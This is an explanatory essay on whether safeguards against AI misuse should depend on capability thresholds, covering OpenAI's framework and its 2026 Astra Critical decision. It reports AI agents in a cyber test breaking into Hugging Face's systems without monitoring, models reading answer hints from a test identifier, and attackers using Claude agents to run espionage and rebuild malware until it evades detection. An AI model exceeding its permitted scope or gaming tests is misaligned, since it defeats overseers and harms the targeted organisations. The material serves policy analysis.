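# Should safeguards against AI misuse wait for capability thresholds?

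## What it means for a safeguard to be independent of a threshold

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers) try to prevent it with filters, account checks, monitoring and limits on access. Many have published policies of adding their strongest protections when tests show that a model can do some specified dangerous thing. It is doubtful that protections should always wait for such a result, because criminals and states already misuse models that developers rate below the dangerous level. A test may also understate what a well-funded attacker can do with a model, because the same model can do more when its user applies more computing power to each task.

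Two rules from 2026 show the alternatives. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines levels of dangerous capability. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing every stage. OpenAI had earlier thought Astra might reach this level and ran more evaluations before deciding. Astra was the first model it placed there, and its policy calls for stronger safeguards at that level.

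On 2 December a European Union ban began to apply to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a news summary of the deal behind the ban, says it forbids selling a system made for that purpose, selling a system without reasonable safety measures against it, and using a system to produce such material. According to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the duty to take safety measures covers only systems for which such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, so it does not apply to a program that can only write text. But the duty does not depend on how a model performs on a test or how much computation went into its training. It applies to a two-person start-up's image generator from the same day as a large company's flagship. Fines run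 up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The safety measures that the EU requires are threshold-independent safeguards, meaning that they apply even if no one has determined that a model has reached a capability or compute threshold. "Threshold-independent" is not an established term.

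### Misuse, safeguards and uplift

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents, incompetent use, and harm that a system causes on its own without anyone intending it. Anderljung and Hazell admit that misuse is a political concept because people disagree about what counts as harmful, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harm.

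A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, easier to detect or less damaging. This definition is deliberately broad enough to include both a filter on a chatbot's answers and a chemical supplier's checks on who orders what, even though the supplier doesn't work with AI models.

Uplift is how much a model raises an adversary's chance of success, or lowers the cost, compared with the other means available. An adversary is any person, criminal group or state that tries to use AI to cause harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pictures uplift as a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, AI adds a few more, and the rungs still missing separate the actor from the harm. A trained virologist and a teenager will get different rungs from the same model, so a model's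 uplift can't be given as a single figure.

The figure also depends on the baseline. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, found that some members' policies measured uplift against the resources of a fixed past year and others against whatever was publicly available at the time. With a moving baseline, each new model can look like a small addition while the total capability available to the public keeps growing. A fixed baseline avoids that, but it becomes a less accurate measure of the options adversaries really have. The Forum did not recommend either baseline. It also found no agreed meaning for "significant" uplift, although every threshold it reviewed used that word or a near-synonym. Marginal risk, a term often used alongside uplift, is the risk a model adds beyond what adversaries could already do without it.

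### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation at which legal or voluntary duties begin. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as posing "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate it, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Compute thresholds are attractive because developers can measure training computation easily and forecast it early, but computation is only weakly linked to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warns that a compute threshold can miss small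 models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large harmless ones.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Critical level is an example. The threshold developers share most widely is whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. Carnegie Endowment (2024) called such capabilities "tripwires" and proposed that each be tied to a plausible account of how it would lead to harm.

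Risk thresholds limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly, without relying on proxies. Aviation has used them for decades. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI threshold in the form Koessler and colleagues suggest might hold that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. It is hard to estimate whether a given model stays within such a limit, because AI has no history comparable to the failure records and well-understood failure modes that aviation regulators can draw on.

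Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a company first decides how much risk is tolerable, then models the paths from a capability to a harm, and sets its trigger at the level of capability where the risk would exceed that limit. Risk estimates would inform the trigger but not determine it.

Koessler and colleagues note that risk depends not only on a model's capabilities but also on how many malicious actors there are, how competent and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Someone who derives a capability threshold from a risk limit has to assume values for all of these other factors. If the number of capable attackers doubles a year later, the same model becomes more dangerous, but the threshold stays the same.

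### The chain from intention to harm

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. An adversary who wants to cause harm must first acquire the necessary capabilities, usually some from AI and some from elsewhere. The adversary then carries out the misuse, which reaches its victims by some route. Afterwards, other people respond by punishing the perpetrator, compensating the victims or changing the rules. Safeguards can act at each stage.

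*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter version of Anderljung and Hazell's argument, describes safeguards against pornographic deepfakes at successive stages of misuse. A company can block its image generator from producing sexual imagery, and can decline to publish the model so that users cannot remove the block. If someone makes the images anyway, platforms can identify them and stop people from sharing them. Afterwards, the company can close the user's account, and courts can punish offenders where the law allows.

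A case from chemistry shows why the non-AI capabilities matter. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxic molecules, and changed it to reward them. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins and predicted that some were more lethal than the nerve agent VX. No plausible compute threshold would cover a program that runs on an old laptop. But somebody still has to make the substance before it can be used as a weapon. Companies that synthesise chemicals to order can screen orders and cooperate with the police, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts many precursors. Anderljung and Hazell think such measures probably matter more here than restrictions on the software.

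Some safeguards early in the chain don't stop misuse by themselves, but they give investigators evidence to use later. For example, a provider might keep a log of outputs or be able to trace a text back to the account that generated it.

### The trade-off between misuse and use

Nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses also gets in the way of good ones. A question about the best way to hack a particular network might come from a criminal or from the person whose job is to defend it, and the model's developer often can't tell which. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios:

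Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on the misuses ÷ average effect on the uses)

(One sentence in the paper inverts the targetedness ratio, but the formula fits the paper's argument.) When the product is above 1, the harm the safeguard prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys.

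As a hypothetical example, suppose a service receives one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and the average misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. The value ratio is 0.1. A filter that blocks 90% of the misuses and 1% of the legitimate requests has a targetedness ratio of 90, and the product is 9, so the filter is well worth having. If the model is weaker, and the average misuse does only 10 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good, the product for the same filter is 0.09, which means it destroys about eleven times as much value as it saves.

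That is the best argument for thresholds. A safeguard that makes sense on a very capable model can be a waste on a feeble one, and testing is a way to find out which model one has. But the weaker model's score can rise too, if the safeguard becomes more precise. A filter that caught the same 90% of misuses while blocking one legitimate request in 100,000 would score 90 even there. Precision of that sort is hard to get from single messages, which is why Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking at a user's behaviour across many outputs. (Their formula also leaves out the cost of building the safeguard, and it has no term for privacy, which is a real concern when companies keep logs.)

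Safeguards later in the chain tend to be more precise. A rule that forbids a language model to write anything about violence will block novelists as well as criminals, whereas a platform can examine a particular image before removing it as abusive. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer late safeguards where these suffice. They favour restricting capabilities when the harm would be very large, when later measures work poorly, or when there is a way to restrict access without affecting most legitimate users.

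### Three ways to be independent

A safeguard can apply regardless of a model's test scores. The EU's ban on AI nudification apps requires providers to have adequate protections whatever their models score. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Such safeguards predate the ban. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2, which it previewed in 2022, the year before it published its Preparedness Framework. Baseline safeguards are the minimum set that a policy requires for every model or service in its scope.

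A safeguard can also have a different trigger, such as who the user is or what an account does. A provider might check new customers against lists of known scammers, or restrict an account that keeps producing text suited to targeted phishing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues for attention to the user because existing thresholds specify what developers must do as capability rises but little about who may obtain the capability. The access tiers it proposes can reuse developers' existing thresholds, so checking users does not guarantee independence. Independence depends on the condition that switches the safeguard on. An identity check that every customer must pass is independent of a threshold, but the same check is not independent if a company introduces it only for models that reach the Critical level.

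Finally, a safeguard can act outside the AI system, on the target of an attack or on the physical materials an attacker needs. An email system can flag a message because the sender's address closely imitates a known contact's, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that this independence from the source may make such defences more robust over the long run. Order screening at a chemical synthesis company similarly works against an adversary who uses a model that nobody has tested, or no model at all.

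### Whether a safeguard applies, and how strictly

A safeguard is independent of a threshold if it applies whether or not a model has reached that threshold, but it can still become stricter as models become more capable. For example, a company could monitor accounts on all its models, but assign more human reviewers and set a lower bar for suspicion for the strongest ones. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that firms that rent out computing power may similarly need stricter checks on customers as they provide more of it.

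Older industries already combine thresholds with safeguards that don't depend on them. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Many safety-critical industries have a similar middle band, where operators must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An operator in this band cannot stop working on safety just because the risk is well below the upper limit. Critics say the principle is vague and can stifle innovation, and an AI version would face the same complaints.

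Graded strictness still requires capability tests, since someone has to judge how capable a model is to decide how closely to watch its users. But a mistake does less harm. If a company underrates a model, its monitoring will be weaker than it should be, whereas monitoring that depended on a threshold would not have been turned on at all.

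## How a capability threshold turns safeguards on

Frontier developers that tie safeguards to thresholds follow much the same procedure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the steps: identify the serious risks, set capability thresholds, test whether a model has reached one, and add safeguards if the model could enable serious harm without them. Every Forum member has published such a policy, and all of these policies cover advanced cyberattacks. OpenAI's policy is a good one to examine in detail because Astra went through the whole procedure in 2026.

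### From threat model to release

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause a harm and how an AI system would help them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits this work to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to such harm and testers can measure it. The harm must also be impossible to cause with older tools (those of 2021, for example), and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

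These criteria leave out most of the misuse that people encounter. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now deals with influence operations through usage rules and investigations. A fraud that empties a few hundred bank accounts also falls far short of that definition. OpenAI notes that its other safeguards address many lesser harms, but no threshold in the framework turns those safeguards on.

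Each tracked area has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

Testers have to find out what the model could do for someone trying hard, so they try to bring out the most it can do, which is called elicitation. OpenAI uses the strongest settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and its best scaffolds (software that gives a model tools, memory or several cooperating copies). Automated tests come first, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. "Deep dives" can follow, such as testing by human experts or laboratory studies by outside groups.

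A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It weighs the scores along with all the other evidence, including how reliable the tests were. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI needs a second report listing each way the harm could happen, the safeguards against it and the evidence that they work. For malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model resists attempts to extract the dangerous ability, that monitoring would catch abusers in time, or that the people with access wouldn't use it for harm. The group can recommend release, more testing or different safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a committee of the board.

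A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs these safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

### The inability argument

OpenAI can release a model below High without any of this. The justification is the inability argument, the claim that a model is safe to release because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. OpenAI relied on this argument until 2025. It wrote in the framework that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, had not been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. If that is right, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) hardly matter for those risks, because a user who defeated every safeguard would still gain too little help to cause severe harm.

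The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on any safeguard working. Nobody can extract an ability that a model doesn't have, even when filters miss things and reviewers misread alerts.

To show that a model can't do something, a developer needs an upper limit on the model's abilities. OpenAI itself regards a single round of testing as giving only a lower limit, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model. A failed test shows only that the testers did not get the model to succeed with the tools and budget they had.

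The inability argument is still strong while models fail easy tests by a wide margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, even though passing them would not prove that it had. Such a test has to be easier than the dangerous task. For example, a model that can't exploit a published flaw in a practice program is unlikely to find and exploit an unknown one in a well-defended browser. The argument weakens once models pass the easy tests, because failing a hard test leaves much more doubt about what a better-equipped user could do.

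In precautionary activation, a developer turns on a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI reports having done this without direct evidence that a model had reached it. Doubt then leads to stronger safeguards instead of weaker ones, although the developer still has to judge how much doubt justifies turning them on.

### Where developers draw the lines

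OpenAI's levels for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry are listed below. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a software flaw, and a hardened system is one with added defences against attack.

| Level | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The model removes bottlenecks that keep cyberattacks from scaling up, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Apply High-standard security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
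| Critical | With tools, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human help, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis process by itself | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

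Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, with a similar dividing line. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures to prevent it.

Threshold definitions like these leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, calls the High cyber level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also objects to the word "automating". On a literal reading, a model that makes human hackers far more productive without automating anything from end to end might never count as High.

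### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI anticipated that its models would reach its cyber thresholds. One of its standard tests was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. By December, the company was planning and testing as though each new model could reach the High threshold, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

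In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. It was the first model OpenAI treated that way. OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch, and it also judged GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, to be High.

Astra did well enough on tests in early August that OpenAI could not rule out the next level, Critical. The company announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August. Before the remaining tests were done, it tightened isolation, network access and protection of the model's parameters, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. These measures began 25 days before OpenAI decided that the model had reached the threshold.

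The evidence for that decision came partly from automated tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using another published flaw it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a new test set from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

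The tests closest to the threshold's wording were laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra had source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate copies of itself. After 29 hours it had broken out of a browser's sandbox, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's defences. When asked to adapt the attack to the public version, Astra succeeded in another 12 hours. It also took over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

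Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and its successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical threshold requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular's results support "many" because they cover a range of targets, but the evidence for "hardened" comes mainly from the two products tested in OpenAI's own laboratory. The determination therefore seems to reflect a cautious reading of the threshold more than evidence that clearly meets it.

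On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and, in the same announcement, said its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later with additional training to refuse harmful cyber requests and added monitoring, and limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had already introduced most of the controls on development in response to the doubt of 7 August, so the confirmation mainly affected the terms of release.

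Between the two dates OpenAI had decided that its framework was too narrow. In July, agents running one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Monitoring had not been running on the model responsible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The break-in was not misuse, since no malicious user was involved, but misuse safeguards can fail in the same way. If they wait for someone to recognise a capability, they will be missing whenever that recognition comes late.

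OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains the change of approach. Developing and testing a very capable model had become risky in itself, and the company wanted evidence of good behaviour throughout training, whereas the framework had concentrated on the decision to deploy. OpenAI had previously monitored internal use and the main training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. This is still a capability threshold, but it is lower than Critical, and staff can apply it by comparing a new model with Sol.

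OpenAI promised to revise the framework, but no new version seems to have appeared by the end of November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes changes in the company's practice. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The company has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It monitors its frontier models in most settings, both inside and outside the company.

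### The case for thresholds

The Astra episode shows how burdensome strong safeguards can be. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. It also reports that stricter isolation has brought great cost and delay to its research, and it warned customers that the checks on Astra would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including network defence. Under Anderljung and Hazell's trade-off, these burdens would clearly not be justified for a small model that summarises documents. A threshold limits them to the models whose successful misuse would do the most harm.

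Thresholds also let a company make its promises before it has a product to sell. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, when no model was near these levels. By August 2026 it had a flagship model almost ready and strong commercial reasons to call it High. A manager who wanted to slow down could point to a framework the company had already adopted, instead of arguing from scratch that safety was worth a delay. The company did pause work on Astra, but it is harder to say how much the framework contributed, because the Hugging Face break-in was also a reason to slow down. OpenAI links its two-week pause in training to the break-in, and the additional restrictions of 7 August to the threshold.

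A public threshold also lets outsiders compare the wording of Critical with Irregular's results and check whether the company judged correctly, which they couldn't do with a general promise to be careful. And if a company can see that it is approaching a threshold, it has time to prepare. OpenAI did this in December 2025, when it began planning for High models before it had one.

Supporters can add that mistakes just below the threshold may be recoverable. The forum post predicts that small-scale misuse of biological and cyber abilities will happen, and be noticed, before large-scale misuse. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can then withdraw it. This is a reasonable defence of light safeguards on weaker hosted models, as long as somebody is watching for small-scale misuse. It does not apply to a model that users have already downloaded.

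### Objections

Risk rises gradually, but a threshold divides models into those that need strong safeguards and those that don't. The *Frontier Governance Framework* illustrates the difficulty. Its lowest cyber tier, one below the level that matches High, covers models that offer no more than public resources do, but also models that may give "material technical assistance" to active operations using known methods. The examples, which would be serious crimes, include coordinated campaigns against several organisations and advice on prolonging a campaign.

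Where the threshold falls also depends on how much harm a company decides to count. The *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer document in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would count as a catastrophe under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but would be too small to count under the *Preparedness Framework*.

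More tiers would make each increase in safeguards smaller, and precautionary activation makes each increase happen earlier. With either change, safeguards would still increase in steps rather than gradually, and models below the lowest threshold would still have only the safeguards the company chooses to provide. OpenAI seems to accept that thresholds are unsuitable for some harms. It suggests that harmful manipulation, such as an influence operation, may be best addressed by monitoring after release rather than by tests before it.

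A second difficulty is that test scores are only loosely related to harm. OpenAI has retired the capture-the-flag exercise it used to assess the High level, because models now do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Its tests for the Critical level in biology are newer and measure the danger less directly. In one, the model predicts how well proteins from three bat coronaviruses let a virus enter cells carrying 35 different mammalian proteins. OpenAI says this task is less relevant to a threat than the design work it stands in for, because it concerns existing proteins and involves no new mutations. Astra's best score was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI based that threshold on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls it preliminary and difficult to set.

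A score of 0.45 doesn't put a model 60% of the way to a biological catastrophe, and a model scoring 0.74 isn't certain to be safe. The measurement can also go wrong for mundane reasons. OpenAI withdrew an older biology test partly because an identifier in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true", and some versions of the model inferred from it that only one of the five options was correct. Such errors make a model look more capable than it is, as contamination did in ExploitBench. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous error for misuse because it leaves safeguards off.

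OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders, and top management can reject its recommendations. Outside testing takes place if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and a suitable tester is available. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the preparedness team responsible for this work, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

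The Astra determination is some evidence against the suspicion that a company will always judge in its own favour, because OpenAI chose the more burdensome label when it could have used Irregular's results as an excuse not to. But OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough, and there it had far more discretion. Others can compare the evidence with the published threshold, but the framework's test for safeguards, "sufficiently minimize", has no number attached, and in 2025 the forum post described the level of assurance required as very unclear. OpenAI released a summary of its internal report on the safeguards and withheld details that might help attackers. This is sensible, but it means outsiders must take the conclusion largely on trust.

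Companies can also rewrite their commitments, even those meant to hold under competition. OpenAI once said that it would release no model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision of its framework allowed it to release high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and to consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the revised framework, OpenAI can lower its safeguards because of a rival only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival.

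In the 2025 version, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had updated the framework. OpenAI paused the work that did not comply with its new controls, continued some smaller-scale work under them, and described its safeguards when it released Astra. It is hard to tell whether this honoured the commitment to halt, because the framework contains no Critical standard to compare the safeguards with.

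Some revision is good. A text written in 2023 could not have accounted for the Hugging Face break-in, and the August 2026 changes made OpenAI's practice stricter. It is worrying, though, that the same company writes the rule, applies it and decides when it is out of date.

### Proposed repairs

One repair, proposed by Pistillo (2025), is to watch for precursor capabilities, the smaller abilities a model needs before it can acquire a dangerous one. For the Critical cyber level, a precursor might be the ability to write an exploit for a flaw someone else found. A developer that saw this ability appear could start building safeguards, or inform a government, while the model was still some way from the threshold. This would help with underestimation, since testers can detect a modest ability more reliably than they can rule out an extreme one. It works less well if models move quickly from precursor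 to dangerous capability. In Sandbox Bench, a test where models try to break software of the kind used in OpenAI's internal systems, Sol broke one of 22 targets and Astra, the next flagship, broke ten.

Researchers proposed in January 2026 that cyber thresholds should be probabilistic, so that a developer reports how likely a level of risk is instead of answering yes or no. In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. 90% of models above the threshold would pass the developer's test, as would 30% of those below it. If the model passes, the chance rises to 43%, and if it fails, the chance falls to about 3%. If a policy required strong safeguards whenever the chance exceeded 10%, they would be on before the test, and the developer could relax them only if the model failed.

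"Cannot rule out" would become a number that outsiders could dispute. But someone has to come up with the 20%, the 90% and the 30%, and there is little history to base them on for new models. Koessler and colleagues prefer to let risk estimates inform a trigger but not determine it, and that preference applies here too.

OpenAI's recent suggestions instead favour limits that competing companies would share. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes Pachocki's 22 November proposal. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On OpenAI's current test data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki linked figures below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they can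 better understand and monitor what their models do. Eight days later, OpenAI called on leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026).

A shared limit would address the problem of a rival releasing first, but only if rivals signed up, and The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had. It would do less to connect what is measured with harm. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't map directly onto particular tasks and that companies use different test data. He also points out that a model can become more capable by reasoning longer before it answers, with no change in its perplexity.

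## What adversaries already do with AI

Capability tests estimate what a model could do for a determined attacker. AI companies also have direct evidence of how attackers use the models they sell, because they can inspect the accounts they ban. The largest published collection of this evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Except in one case of copying a model's abilities, the users worked with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos, which are newer and have stronger safeguards.

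That pattern has several possible explanations. The safeguards on Fable and Mythos may have worked, attackers may have found the other models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The general public also has no access to Mythos.

The table lists some of the better-documented cases. The last comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, and the others come from Anthropic.

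| Adversary | Task | When | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage group, probably backed by the Chinese state (GTG-1002) | Breaking into government and infrastructure networks | Disclosed November 2025 | Claude Code, version not given |
| Russian-speaking espionage group (GTG-20006) | Stealing mail and drone technology, mainly from Ukraine | December 2025 to August 2026 | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective | Data theft and extortion | December 2025 to August 2026 | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus |
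| French-speaking activist working alone | Hacking European parties and exposing their supporters | Spring 2026 | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | December 2025 to August 2026 | Claude Code, version not given |
| App studio in China | Fake dating profiles | April 2026 | Claude and other companies' models |
| Scientist outside the United States | Planning experiments on avian influenza | Discovered May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 |
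| Customer of an unauthorised reseller | Grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox | 2026 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Russian operators of a fake think tank | Influencing opinion in Latin America | Disclosed October 2026 | ChatGPT, version not given |

The companies seldom name the exact model version or give its rating at the time. Biology is a partial exception. Anthropic puts Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 in its weakest class and considers them unable to do expert-level research.

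### Espionage and extortion

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's coding tool. It also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by the group GTG-1002 against about 30 organisations, and estimated that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

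*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the group did this by connecting Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools. The model could then scan a network, decide what to probe next and use stolen credentials to reach more machines without waiting for a human. People set the goals and directed the final download of stolen data.

Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They counted how many techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods, each user had sought help with. GTG-1002 used 30. Dozens of medium-risk users each had about as many, and some low-risk users had more. GTG-1002's scaffold set it apart by linking the techniques into one continuous operation. Testing the model's skill at each technique separately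 would not have revealed that difference.

Most of the 832 users wanted simpler help. About 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mainly malware, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. Guru and colleagues scored 33.5% of users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56.1% in the next six. They had picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their score also includes how much the model could contribute, so a better model could raise it even if users behaved the same way. But users also asked more often for help with work inside a victim's network, which is harder to attribute to the scoring.

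Cases from 2026 suggest how much a small group can now attempt. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to the Russian state group known as Midnight Blizzard, had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it until those products no longer detected it. New detections used to slow attackers down, but this group could respond to each one with little human effort. The group targeted more than 20 organisations. Microsoft had described one of its methods, which reached victims through hotel WiFi, in a July 2026 report under the name CaptiveCrunch.

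A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a site where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement. In China, a group that included two undergraduates ran AI agents around the clock to search for unknown flaws in network equipment. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

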